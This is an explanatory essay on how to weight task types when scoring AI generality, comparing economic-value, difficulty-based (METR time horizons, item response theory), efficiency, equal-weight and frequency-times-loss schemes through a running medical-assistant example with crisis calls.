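A price reflects what a service is worth to the buyer who values it least, so total spending can be far less than what the service is worth to all its buyers. Suppose ten patients would pay $1,000, $900, $800 and so on down to $100 for a diagnosis, and the price is $100. They spend $1,000 in total, but the ten diagnoses are worth $5,500 to them. Ten customers who would each pay at most $100 for a better holiday itinerary also spend $1,000 at that price, but the itineraries are worth only $1,000 to them. The two services get the same economic weight.

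One argument for using prices is that most practical decisions are about small changes. If a clinic is deciding whether to let an AI handle one more diagnosis, the price is roughly what that diagnosis is worth. This argument works well for forecasting gradual automation, but less well for judging generality, which depends on whether a system can do a whole type of task at all. The total value of that type of task seems more relevant to generality, but it is much harder to measure than a price.

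Some work has no price. GDP and employment records leave out unpaid care, and volunteers answer many crisis lines. For other work, the price is a poor measure of importance. Fire crews earn the same for an hour of maintenance as for an hour of rescuing people, because their employer is largely paying them to be ready. GDPval's formula has the same problem with quick decisions. If a nurse on $45 an hour spots a dangerous drug combination in two minutes, the formula values that work at $1.50. GDPval might not even include such a task, since OpenAI's automatic screening flagged tasks that looked like five minutes' work. It would also exclude a crisis call, because it leaves out tasks that require communication between people.

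Economists can fill some of these gaps. They can value unpaid care at what a paid carer would earn for the same hours, and readiness at what it costs to maintain. In the medical assistant example, the ten crisis calls brought in $1,000 and had 0.4% of the weight. If the designer instead values them at the $50,000 a year the clinic would have to spend to keep trained staff available for them, their weight rises to 15.6%. The assistant's score then falls from 92.4% to 85.9%, below the clinic's 90% pass level.

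The reply works, but it weakens the original argument. The designer now has to decide which unpaid work to include and how to price it, and using prices was supposed to make such decisions unnecessary. Valuing readiness by the harm it prevents would go further, since it would amount to weighting tasks by the harm that failure would cause.

### When AI makes a task cheap

More than half of England's workers once worked in farming. Machines now do most of the work those workers did, yet few people would say that farm machinery does most of the economically valuable work in England. Food became cheap, people moved to other jobs, and farming shrank to a small part of the economy. If AI makes a task cheap to do, the task's economic weight can shrink in the same way.

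Suppose a country buys 60 units of farm work and 40 units of other work, all at $1 a unit. Then machines take over farming completely, and the price of farm work falls to 5 cents a unit. People now buy 80 units of farm work for $4 in total, and 96 units of other work for $96. Machines can do 60% of the economy's work when it is valued at the old prices and quantities, but only 4% at the new ones. Most of the drop comes from the lower price, since farming would still make up 45% of the total if the new quantities were valued at the old prices.

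Statisticians who measure inflation similarly choose between tracking the cost of what people used to buy and the cost of what people buy now, and the two baskets give different rates. Mazeika and colleagues chose a fixed basket for "autoflation", their measure of how much AI reduces the cost of all the projects in the Remote Labor Index. They add up the cost of the cheapest acceptable option, human or AI, for each project and compare the total with what the freelancers charged. If an AI can do a $100 project for $10 but can't do a $900 project, the total falls from $1,000 to $910, a saving of 9%. The cost-savings score on Scale Labs' leaderboard is instead the average percentage saved per project, which in this case is 45%.

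Weights from an older economy measure how much of the work that people used to do a machine can do now. They also keep a machine's score from falling when its success shrinks the economic share of the tasks it does. Someone in 1800 who learned only that farm machinery is a tiny part of a modern economy would badly underestimate how much that machinery changed. But old weights can overstate generality. A collection of tractors, looms and other specialized machines might do more than half of the work people did in 1700, even though none of those machines is general.

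New weights, by contrast, shift towards whatever machines still can't do, so a system could take over one task after another and never reach half of the total. If AI did all remote work for almost nothing while manual work stayed expensive, most spending might go on manual work, and the AI wouldn't meet the definition. Some people would accept that result, because such an AI couldn't do most of what people were then being paid to do.

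*Joules-to-GDP* contains a small example of the same shift. Zeinali and colleagues valued GLM 5.2's work first by how long experts took to do the same tasks without AI, then by how long other experts took with AI. The net value of GLM 5.2's work fell by about half, although its output, the verdicts on its quality and the wages stayed the same. Zeinali and colleagues recommend recomputing their results as work changes.

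Reporting scores under both the old and new weights would be most informative. Mazeika and colleagues illustrate why with the electronic calculator, which took over the work of human calculators but couldn't do the jobs those people moved on to. They expect an AI that can do all current remote work, without having merely specialized in the test, to be general enough to take on new jobs as they appear. Such an AI would score well under the old weights and, at least for remote work, the new ones, while a calculator would score well only under the old weights.

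### Valuable but narrow

Revenue is a poor measure of generality because a product can earn billions by doing one thing well. Software that only chooses which advertisements to show might be worth more than a system that can hold a conversation, diagnose a disease and plan a journey, each as well as an average adult.

This objection mostly doesn't apply to OpenAI's definition, which requires a system to outperform humans at most economically valuable work, regardless of how much the system earns. No single task makes up close to half of a modern economy. Even sales, the largest of the 13 categories in *Joules-to-GDP*, has only 20% of the weight, spread over eight occupations.

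A system could still reach half with large gaps in what it can do. The 20 occupations in sales, management and office support have 53.8% of the GDP weight in that battery. An AI that outperformed people in those occupations would count as doing most of the work, even if it failed every task set for nurses, pharmacists, lawyers, engineers and software developers.

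## Counting tasks by difficulty

Weighting tasks by economic value can give an AI a lot of credit for doing large amounts of routine office work. Another proposal gives most of the weight to hard tasks, regardless of who pays for them or how rarely they come up.

The best reason to count tasks by difficulty is that easy tasks no longer separate one system from another. METR's software tests include 66 single-step tasks that take a programmer at most 30 seconds, such as picking the file most likely to contain a password. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) report in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* that an early version of GPT-4 succeeded at 98% of these and the later o1 at 100%. On a set of tasks that take people between a minute and 30 hours, GPT-4 scored 23% and o1 scored 54%.

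Success on a hard task can also be evidence of ability on easier ones. Someone who can solve differential equations can almost certainly add fractions, but the reverse is often false. This is a reason to give hard tasks more weight as evidence of ability, but it doesn't show that they are more important.

Hernández-Orallo (2014), in *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests*, gives a formula for such a score:

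I = Σ hᵉ × (share of problems of difficulty h that the system solves)

The designer chooses the exponent e. With e = 0, all difficulty levels count equally, and with e = 1, difficulty 12 counts twice as much as difficulty 6. Hernández-Orallo thinks harder problems should get more weight than easy ones, or at least as much.

### Three measures of difficulty

METR measures difficulty by how long a task takes a skilled person. It averages the times of the people who succeeded (or estimates a time if nobody did), then fits a curve to each AI's results:

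p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the AI's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The AI's time horizon, h, is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. If h is one hour and β is 1, the AI succeeds at 80% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks.

In early 2025 the best horizon was about 110 minutes. METR published an update in November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

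How long a task takes a human depends on who does it. When METR gave outside contractors some real problems from its own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. The AI models did as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the staff's times would predict.

Item response theory, which psychologists use to design and score exams, instead works out difficulty from the pattern of who passes and who fails. Its standard model is:

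p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

In this formula, e is the constant 2.718…, θ is the test-taker's ability, and b is the task's difficulty, meaning the ability at which a test-taker has a 50% chance of success. The task's discrimination, a, is how sharply the chance of success rises around that point. A test-taker whose ability is one unit above the difficulty succeeds 73% of the time if a is 1, and 95% of the time if a is 3.

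METR's curve is related to this model, but METR fixes the task difficulties in advance and gives each AI its own slope, while item response theory gives each task its own slope. One advantage of METR's approach, Kwa and colleagues point out, is that an AI's horizon doesn't depend on which other systems took the test. Under item response theory it can, because the difficulties are estimated from the test-takers' results.

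Under item response theory, the ideal weight for a task is its discrimination, regardless of its difficulty. If the model is right, the summed discrimination of the tasks a system solved captures everything the results reveal about its ability. If two tasks discriminate equally well, solving only the hard one therefore earns the same ability estimate as solving only the easy one.

Difficulty matters when the tester chooses which tasks to set. The information a task gives about ability is a²p(1 − p), where p is the system's chance of success and a is how sharply the task distinguishes between levels of ability. This is highest when the system has an even chance, and about 25 times lower when the chance is 1% or 99%. Tasks near the limit of what a system can do therefore give the most evidence, but that limit moves. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) described METR's tasks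 as nearly saturated by March 2026. The estimated time horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

Hernández-Orallo measures a task's difficulty by the resources its solution requires. For the C-test, a set of letter-sequence puzzles, he and his colleagues took the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the sequence and added the logarithm of its running time. The series a, d, g, j (next letter m) has a difficulty of 9. The series a, a, z, c, y, e, x (next letter g) has a difficulty of 12 because it interleaves two patterns.

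Tedious work raises this measure much less than it raises METR's. Checking 1,000 invoices against a rule might take a clerk 1,000 times as long as checking one, but because of the logarithm it adds only about ten units of difficulty. The measure also separates a complicated task from a complicated solution, since a very complex situation can have a simple answer. Its practical weakness is that nobody knows how to calculate it for a task like medical diagnosis.

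### Capability and generality

A difficulty scale also makes it possible to measure how general a system is separately from how good it is. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) compares two agents that both average 62.5% on six tasks. The first looks more general at the task level, because it gets a partial score on every task while the second fails two completely. Sorting the questions by difficulty makes the second look more general, because it is reliable on easy questions and fails the hard ones. The first misses questions at every level and gets everything wrong in one of the four subject areas.

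They therefore define generality as solving the whole range of tasks up to some level of difficulty. If ψ(h) is the agent's success rate on tasks of difficulty h, then:

- Capability: Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh
- Spread: S = √(2M − Ψ²), where M = ∫ h·ψ(h) dh
- Generality: Γ = 1/S

Capability is the area under the success curve. An agent that solves everything up to difficulty 5 and nothing harder has a capability of 5, a spread of zero and infinite generality. Spread grows when an agent fails easy tasks and solves harder ones instead.

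The table compares three invented agents on tasks with difficulties from 0 to 10. The fourth column gives a score that weights each task by its difficulty.

| Agent | Success, difficulty 0–5 | Success, difficulty 5–10 | Difficulty-weighted score | Capability | Spread | Generality |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 90% | 10% | 30% | 5 | 2.2 | 0.45 |
| B | 50% | 50% | 50% | 5 | 5.0 | 0.20 |
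| C | 10% | 90% | 70% | 5 | 6.7 | 0.15 |

The three are equally capable, but the difficulty-weighted score ranks them in the opposite order from generality. M is that score before scaling, so among equally capable agents, a higher score means a greater spread and therefore lower generality.

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues compared 48 people with 12 computer programs on letter series and found two specialists among the programs. These two looked for arithmetic progressions and did very well overall, but they were less general than most of the people because they solved some difficult series of that kind and missed simple series of other kinds. People can also do worse on easier tasks than on harder ones, as 13% of the 496 participants did in a maze test.

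The generality figure means little without the capability figure, because a system that can do only trivial things can be perfectly general by this definition. An AI would need high generality up to a human level of difficulty to count as generally intelligent in the human sense.

### What METR's weights change

METR places each AI on a scale of task difficulty, so it doesn't have to decide how many one-hour tasks an eight-hour task is worth. Its only task weights are the square-root weights described earlier, which stop large families of similar tasks from dominating the results. Kwa and colleagues use them because an AI's results on tasks in the same family tend to be correlated. The growth trend also held when they weighted all tasks equally and when they weighted all families equally.

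The weights also matter little for individual models. METR (2026) found in March that dropping them changed time horizons by less than 10%. The choice of tasks matters much more, and often leaves a horizon uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. Removing the publicly available tasks, about 15% of the total, cut Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to just over 7. Almost all of that drop came from a few machine-learning problems on which the model had done unusually well.

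As a check, METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, fell from 12 hours to 9, while the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time nearly doubled, to over two hours. The 50% horizon fell because a few failures on very easy tasks had flattened the fitted curve, keeping it above 50% for longer tasks. A longer 50% horizon can therefore partly reflect failures on easy tasks, even though such failures should lower a measure of generality.

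Estimates of the growth rate are more robust than estimates of the time horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human task times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

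### Chollet's efficiency measure

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC-AGI tests, objects to measuring intelligence by skill, even at hard tasks. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. ARC Prize, which runs the tests, explains in *ARC-AGI Series* that with unlimited training data, developers can raise a system's skill at a task without making it better at handling anything new. It defines AGI as a system that learns as efficiently as humans do.

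Chollet's formula averages over a chosen range of tasks. In simplified form, each task contributes:

weight × skill × generalization difficulty ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

Generalization difficulty is roughly the share of the solution that the system couldn't have got from its training. It depends on what the system has already seen, so the same task can be hard for one system and easy for another. A model trained on thousands of cases of a rare disease would get far less credit for diagnosing it than one that worked out the diagnosis from a single case description.

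In Chollet's formula, each task's weight is the value that the evaluator places on skill at that task. The formula changes what the evaluator measures on each task, but the evaluator still has to decide how much a crisis call should count compared with a puzzle.

The ARC-AGI tests apply this idea with tasks that are easy for people, hard for AI, and require only basic knowledge that people are born with or learn very early. In ARC-AGI-3, the player must figure out how an unfamiliar interactive environment works. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment, while the leading models scored under 1%. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79% on the standard setup, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the same setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize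 results quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

That is a large improvement in eight months, but by Chollet's argument, we can't tell from the scores alone how much of it comes from better learning. Developers may have trained their models on similar puzzles, and Chollet's formula would count that training as experience and divide by it. The gap between one model's scores of 70.3% and 100% also shows how much the software around it matters.

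The results also show that weights based on how hard tasks are for AI can quickly go out of date. A designer using the March results would have given ARC-AGI-3 tasks some of the largest weights in the battery, but by November the best models mostly solved those tasks.

### Hard for people and hard for AI

The main objection to weighting by difficulty is that people and AI systems find different things hard. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) gives simple spatial reasoning and intuitive physics as examples of tasks that are quick for people and hard for AI. AI can also quickly do some tasks that would take people an extremely long time.

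Within software work, the time a task takes a human is a fairly good guide to how hard it is for AI. Kwa and colleagues found that human time explained about 80% of the variation in success rates averaged across models. Even after they allowed for task length, models tended to do unexpectedly badly on the same tasks, with an average correlation of 0.38. This suggests that some tasks are hard for AI in ways that human time doesn't measure. Part of the explanation is what they call messiness, which includes unclear goals, changing conditions and mistakes that can't be undone. They scored tasks on 16 such features, and each extra one lowered success by about 8 percentage points.

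They also made one task harder. The original task was to find a fact in "the AR report", which was somewhere in a set of folders. In the new version, they scrambled the file and folder names and didn't name the report. People's average time rose from 24 minutes to 53, but o1's success rate also rose, from 34% to 50%. In the original version, o1 often searched for the exact phrase "AR report", found nothing because the file's name was slightly different, and guessed. Without the name, it searched more widely.

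The contrast was much larger in 2026. In October OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem in mathematical analysis open since 1991, as OpenAI reports in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). A month later the leading agent still failed more than half of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

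One likely reason is that a computer can check a proof. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, works well in mathematics and coding but is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Checkable answers also help after training, because a system can make many attempts at a proof and discard the failures, while a freelancer's client usually sees only one attempt.

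A designer who weights tasks by difficulty has to choose whose difficulty to measure. Weights based on human difficulty favour research mathematics, where AI is now very strong and most adults would score zero. An average person would therefore do terribly on the test, which makes it a strange way to judge whether a machine has the general abilities that people have.

Weights based on AI difficulty have the opposite problem, because they put the most weight wherever AI fails. The medical assistant from the earlier example scores 76% when the four task types count equally, but only 57% when weighted by its own failure rates. Any system whose scores vary between task types would lose points this way. Using other systems' failure rates is less circular, but similar systems tend to fail at the same things. Kwa and colleagues similarly criticize benchmarks whose designers pick tasks that current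 models struggle with, since this biases the comparison with people.

One task that is easy for people and hard for AI is enough to refute the claim that an AI can do whatever an ordinary person can. But the share of such tasks that a system solves doesn't measure how much of ordinary human ability it has, because the test's designer left out everything the system could already do.

### Rare tasks can be easy

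Rarity and difficulty are separate properties. A new research proof is both rare and hard. Deciding whether a vague stomach pain needs a scan is common and can be very hard. A crisis call is rare, but a good response may be as simple as asking directly about suicide, taking the answer seriously and putting the caller in touch with someone who can help. Some crisis calls are much harder, but mistakes on the simple ones are no less dangerous.

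Difficulty weights would help with only some rare tasks. In the medical example, weighting by expert hours gave crisis calls 15.7% of the total. If a trained responder could handle a call in 12 minutes instead of an hour, that share would fall to 3.6%, even though a failure would do just as much harm.

The 2021 generality measure is better suited to simple crisis calls in one respect, because failing easy tasks lowers an agent's generality. But it averages over all tasks of the same difficulty, so if one in a thousand easy tasks were a crisis call, an assistant could fail every crisis call and its generality would hardly change.

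## Counting every type of task equally

Making crisis calls a separate task type and giving every type the same weight can keep thousands of easy tasks from outweighing them in a test battery's score. In the medical assistant example, this raised the weight of crisis calls from 0.1% under frequency weights to 25%.

The case for equal weights starts from the idea that "general" means broad. A decathlon tests who is good at ten different events, so it doesn't give the 100 metres extra points for being popular or well paid. Similarly, a system that can do nine out of ten kinds of mental work lacks one, however often people need it and whether or not anyone pays for it. Equal weights also stay the same when users change their habits or when AI makes some kind of work cheap.

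### Ten abilities at 10% each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) works out this proposal in detail. It defines AGI as an AI that is at least as versatile and skilled at mental work as a well-educated adult, divides mental work into ten abilities, and gives each ability 10% of the total score.

They adapt the ten from Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory. Psychologists built the theory by giving people many different tests and using factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well.

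Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to prioritize breadth and "to reflect agnosticism" about which abilities matter most. Among people, tests of on-the-spot reasoning strongly predict results on other mental tests, which would justify giving them extra evidence weight. But the same correlation may not hold for AI systems, so they give reasoning 10%, like every other ability.

They scored two models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025. Each ability is worth up to 10 points:

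| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---:|---:|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

The zeros for memory storage come from tests in which the model learns something in one session and must recall it in a new one without search tools, typically after 48 hours' worth of other experiences.

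These profiles are now out of date. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' project page still showed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. Anyone can score a newer model, because the definition is a list of tasks rather than fixed questions, but graders may disagree about what counts as success.

The weights are equal within general knowledge, mathematics and speed, but unequal within the other seven abilities. Speech recognition gets 4% of the total and musical judgement 1%. Avoiding made-up facts gets 4%, while planning gets 1%, the same as moving a mouse pointer quickly. Visual working memory gets 4%, twice the weight of working memory for text, partly because the reading tests already cover some working memory for text.

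Hendrycks and colleagues call their weights one of many possible configurations and say other schemes could be reasonable. They recommend publishing the whole profile, because a system could score 90% with no long-term memory storage.

### Where a crisis call would fit

This battery has no separate test of crisis handling. The closest is theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know, believe or want, which is worth 2%. One example question is whether a shopper is likely to know that the crisps inside a can are mouldy. Commonsense, also worth 2%, includes a question about what would make people angry, and visual processing includes recognizing emotions in faces. A system could pass all of these tests and still give dangerous advice to a suicidal caller.

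Unfamiliar diagnosis is not listed as a type either. The science questions are at the level of advanced high-school courses, and Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave out specialized professional knowledge. Both batteries weight their types equally, but crisis calls have 25% of the weight in the medical example and none as a separate task here. Equal weighting guarantees a rare task a share of the score only if the designer has listed it as a type.

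DeepMind's ten faculties leave more room for a crisis call. Burnell and colleagues make social cognition a separate faculty, which includes responding appropriately in social situations. A crisis call would belong there, alongside a great many ordinary conversations. They also list social cognition among the areas where existing tests have large gaps.

### Six fields of work

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) weight six fields of paid work equally in *AlphaEval*, a battery of 94 tasks from seven companies. They average the scores within each field and then average the six results, so every field has 16.7% of the weight. Each task in the smallest field, human resources (11 tasks), therefore counts about twice as much as each task in the largest, procurement (23 tasks). Lu and colleagues chose equal weights because they think an AI agent ready for real business use should be competent in every field.

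The best of the 14 combinations of model and agent software, Claude Opus 4.6 running in Claude Code, scored 64.4 out of 100. Counting all 94 tasks equally would raise that score to 66.8 and leave all 14 combinations in the same order.

Ranking by economic value changes the order. Opus 4.6 running in OpenAI's Codex had a higher average score than Gemini 3 Pro in Claude Code, 53.5 against 50.8. But Lu and colleagues estimate that Opus's work was worth slightly less, $86,000 to $129,000 compared with $89,000 to $133,000 for Gemini's. Gemini did better in software and finance, which account for more of the total value.

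The fields' names are broader than the tasks in them. All the human resources tasks involve screening résumés. The healthcare tasks involve calculating visit dates for clinical trials and working through rules on insurance and drug coverage. Healthcare accounts for a sixth of the total, but none of its tasks involve diagnosing or talking to a patient.

### How the types are drawn

The most serious problem with equal weights is that the total depends on where the designer draws the lines between types. Suppose a system scores 90 on two types of task and 30 on a third:

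| Division of the same tasks | Scores by type | Average |
|---|---|---:|
| Three types | 90, 90, 30 | 70 |
| Weak type split in two | 90, 90, 30, 30 | 60 |
| Two strong types merged | 90, 30 | 60 |
| One strong type split in two | 90, 90, 90, 30 | 75 |

A designer could bring the average as close to 30 or 90 as they liked by splitting the types of task enough times, without changing the system or the tasks themselves.

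Someone who doesn't know which abilities matter most has no more reason to weight the ten broad abilities equally than to weight their components equally, which weakens the argument from agnosticism. The published score tables divide the ten abilities into 47 components, with ten under speed and only two under memory retrieval. Weighting the 47 equally would give speed 21% of the total and memory retrieval 4%, instead of 10% each.

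Taking task types from a tested theory of human abilities would stop designers from choosing them to suit a favourite system. Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory draws on more than a century of research, and most major intelligence tests for individuals now follow it, at least implicitly. It would give a designer good reason to merge five types of arithmetic into one.

But the theory provides no weights for its groups, which researchers derived from differences between people. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) reviews evidence on whether the groups carry over to AI. Ilić and Gignac compared 591 models on 12 tests and found that models good at one test tended to be good at the others, as is true of people, but the narrower groups of abilities beneath that overall pattern had no clear interpretation. In a preliminary analysis of four benchmarks, Krakauer found that a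 single underlying dimension accounted for 92% of the variation between models in 2023–2024, but only 64% once reasoning models arrived. If the pattern can change that fast, task types that suit one generation of AI may not suit the next.

Research on human thinking also supports more than one list. Burnell and colleagues drew on psychology and neuroscience too, but their ten faculties include attention, metacognition (monitoring and controlling one's own thinking) and social cognition, and leave out speed. They consider speed important but want to measure it separately, because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. They also treat storing and retrieving memories as one faculty, while Hendrycks and colleagues treat them as two. Dropping speed from the 2025 list and merging its two memory faculties, without adding any of DeepMind's other faculties, would raise GPT-5's score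 from 57% to 65%.

A theory of human abilities therefore rules out the most arbitrary divisions but leaves enough freedom to move a score by several points.

The other reply is to report the total under several reasonable divisions, which needs no new testing if the designer has kept the detailed scores. The system in the table averages between 60 and 75, depending on the division, so it would pass a standard of 50 and fail a standard of 80 under all four. The verdict would depend on the division only if the standard fell between 60 and 75.

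This is the better reply for reaching a verdict because it shows whether the choice of types matters. Someone still has to decide which divisions are reasonable, and if all of them include crisis calls under conversation, we can't learn anything about crisis calls from their agreement.

### Equal weights with unequal effects

Even after everyone has agreed on the types, equal weights may not give them equal influence. Consider three invented assistants, with half the weight on letters and half on diagnoses:

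| Assistant | Letters | Diagnoses | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| P | 88 | 80 | 84 |
| Q | 90 | 50 | 70 |
| R | 92 | 20 | 56 |

The assistants rank in the same order on average score as on diagnoses, and in the reverse order on letters. The gap between the best and worst scores is 60 points on diagnoses, which moves the average by 30, and 4 points on letters, which moves it by 2. Although the stated weights are equal, diagnoses have fifteen times as much effect on the differences between assistants.

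The total scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5 differ by 30 points, 19 of which come from reasoning, mathematics and auditory processing. Memory storage, memory retrieval and speed make up 30% of the stated weight but contributed nothing to the difference, because the two models scored the same on all three. In AlphaEval, procurement scores range from 31 to 88 and human resources scores only from 20 to 39, so procurement can separate agents by about three times as many points.

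This matters for rankings and for tracking progress, but much less for judging one system against a fixed standard. If assistant R needs an average of 70 to pass, a point gained on letters helps as much as a point gained on diagnoses.

A designer who wants every task type to have equal influence on a ranking can divide each type's scores by their spread before averaging. The weight of a raw point would then depend on which systems took the test, so adding one terrible system could reorder the others. The adjustment would also magnify the 4-point differences on letters, which might not matter to anyone. DeepMind's percentiles avoid the first problem by comparing each system with a sample of people. They can still magnify small differences, because where most people score about the same, a few points can move a system past a large share of them.

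Reynolds raises a more basic doubt about whether the scores can meaningfully be added. Putting a legal score and a mathematics score on a scale from 0 to 1 gives them the same range, but a gain of 0.05 may not represent the same amount of improvement in both. Equal weights can't fix that, since using them only means treating the two gains as equal.

The 2025 definition has many such pairs. A system earns one point for matching an average well-educated adult's speed with a mouse pointer, and another for moving from above average to the top tenth of people on one version of Raven's matrices, a set of abstract pattern puzzles. Nothing in the scoring shows that these are equal steps towards general intelligence. They also use different human standards, and an adult who was exactly average at the puzzles would get only half the points for them. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a score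 of 100% represents someone highly proficient in everything tested, rather than a typical graduate.

Reynolds accepts that such a sum may adequately describe how a system did on a particular test battery. It is harder to defend as evidence of what the system can do elsewhere. Reynolds calls this the problem of projectibility, which is whether results on observed cases justify a conclusion about unobserved ones.

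That challenges the argument from breadth. A system that passes tests in law, mathematics, coding and spatial reasoning might be generally capable, or it might be relying on something the four tests share, such as a familiar format, short tasks or questions that resemble its training data. Adding a fifth subject in the same format wouldn't distinguish between these explanations. Reynolds recommends changing the suspected shared feature or testing the new kind of case directly, for example by giving a legal AI real research requests instead of questions that come with all the relevant documents.

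## Giving high-stakes tasks extra weight or a pass mark

Equal weights make crisis calls and letters each a quarter of the medical assistant's score, even though a bad letter costs $20 and a mishandled crisis can lead to a death. Two proposals account for this difference. One gives a task more weight the more damage a failure does, and the other sets a pass mark on critical tasks.

### Frequency times loss

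Under the first proposal, the weight of each task type is

wᵢ = fᵢLᵢ ÷ (f₁L₁ + … + fₙLₙ)

where f is how often the task comes up and L is the loss when the system does it badly. The total score, 54.1% for the medical assistant, is then the share of avoidable losses that the system avoids.

That is close to what a clinic wants to know before it relies on the assistant. Multiplying by frequency also keeps very rare disasters from getting too much weight. A task that costs $1 million to fail but comes up once in a thousand years accounts for $1,000 of potential loss a year, about a hundredth as much as a weekly task that costs $2,000 to fail.

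### How exam boards combine the two

People who design professional exams have used the same idea for decades, because a few hours of questions have to stand in for years of practice. Stutsky, Singer and Renaud (2012), in *Determining the weighting and relative importance of CanMEDS roles and competencies*, surveyed Canadian doctors to help plan an assessment for doctors with conditional licences. The doctors rated each competency from 1 to 5 on frequency and on criticality, which means the consequences of doing it wrongly or not at all. Multiplying the two ratings gives an importance score between 1 and 25. The researchers' sources for this formula include a 1989 paper by Kane, Kingsbury, Colton and Estes on test plans for licensing exams.

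Medical expertise came out highest, at 17.7, and health advocacy lowest, at 11.9. Only 88 of the 3,294 doctors who got the email gave usable answers, so the figures are rough.

Exam designers sometimes get a condition's frequency and its importance from different sources. In *Validating the Test Plan Specifications*, O'Neill, Peabody and colleagues checked the American Board of Family Medicine's certification exam against a 2012 national survey of the diagnoses that family doctors encounter. A panel of experts then rated how critical it was to diagnose and treat each condition correctly. For teachers writing their own exams, *The pearls and pitfalls of setting high-quality multiple choice questions* recommends multiplying each condition's frequency by its implications for health, then allocating questions in proportion to the resulting scores. A condition that scores 12, when all the conditions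 together score 120, gets two questions in a 20-question exam.

Ratings make this a much gentler rule than the formula suggests. On a five-point scale, the worst failure can count at most five times as much as the mildest, but in the medical example it costs 50,000 times as much. The clinic's staff might rate the four types like this:

| Task type | Frequency | Criticality | Product | Weight |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
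| Letters | 5 | 1 | 5 | 19.2% |
| Common complaints | 4 | 2 | 8 | 30.8% |
| Unfamiliar diagnoses | 2 | 4 | 8 | 30.8% |
| Crisis calls | 1 | 5 | 5 | 19.2% |

The assistant would score 76.3%, almost the same as with equal weights, and crisis calls would count no more than letters.

Multiplying frequency by criticality also gives more influence to whichever rating varies more. Stutsky and colleagues repeat a warning from the 1989 paper that if criticality ratings are bunched together and frequency ratings are spread out, frequency will mostly decide the result. *Development of examination objectives for the Korean paramedic and emergency medical technician*, a survey of 448 emergency workers, found such a difference in paramedics' ratings, which averaged 3.52 for frequency (standard deviation 2.06) and 5.10 for importance (standard deviation 1.32). Relative to its average, frequency varied more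 than twice as much. The usual remedy is to rescale the criticality ratings before multiplying, but Stutsky and colleagues didn't need to because their two sets of ratings had similar spreads.

Other exam planners add the ratings. *Practice analysis of junior doctors in Ethiopia* adds a frequency rating (1 to 5) to an importance rating (1 to 3), so frequency can change the sum by up to four points and importance by only two. In the clinic's case, adding the two ratings gives every task type 6 points, so they all get equal weight.

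### Disputed and unequal losses

A designer can avoid these problems by estimating actual losses, but people disagree about those too. Most badly handled crisis calls don't end in a death and a few do, so the average loss depends on how often that happens and on what value the designer puts on a life. The assistant's total changes with the estimate:

| Loss per failed crisis call | Weight of crisis calls | Assistant's total |
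|---|---:|---:|
| $100,000 | 28.4% | 64.5% |
| $1,000,000 | 79.9% | 54.1% |
| $10,000,000 | 97.5% | 50.5% |

Estimates of the loss that differ by a factor of 100 give totals only 14 points apart. But if the loss is put at $10 million, the total depends almost entirely on ten phone calls. Handling one more call well would add almost 10 points, while doing the other 9,990 jobs perfectly would add 0.7.

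The size of a loss also depends on whether someone else is there to prevent it. If a nurse listens in and rescues nine out of ten calls that the assistant mishandles, the average loss per failure falls from $1 million to $100,000. The assistant's total rises from 54.1% to 64.5%, although its abilities are the same. That makes sense for a score meant to guide a particular clinic, but it is odd for a measure of how general a system is.

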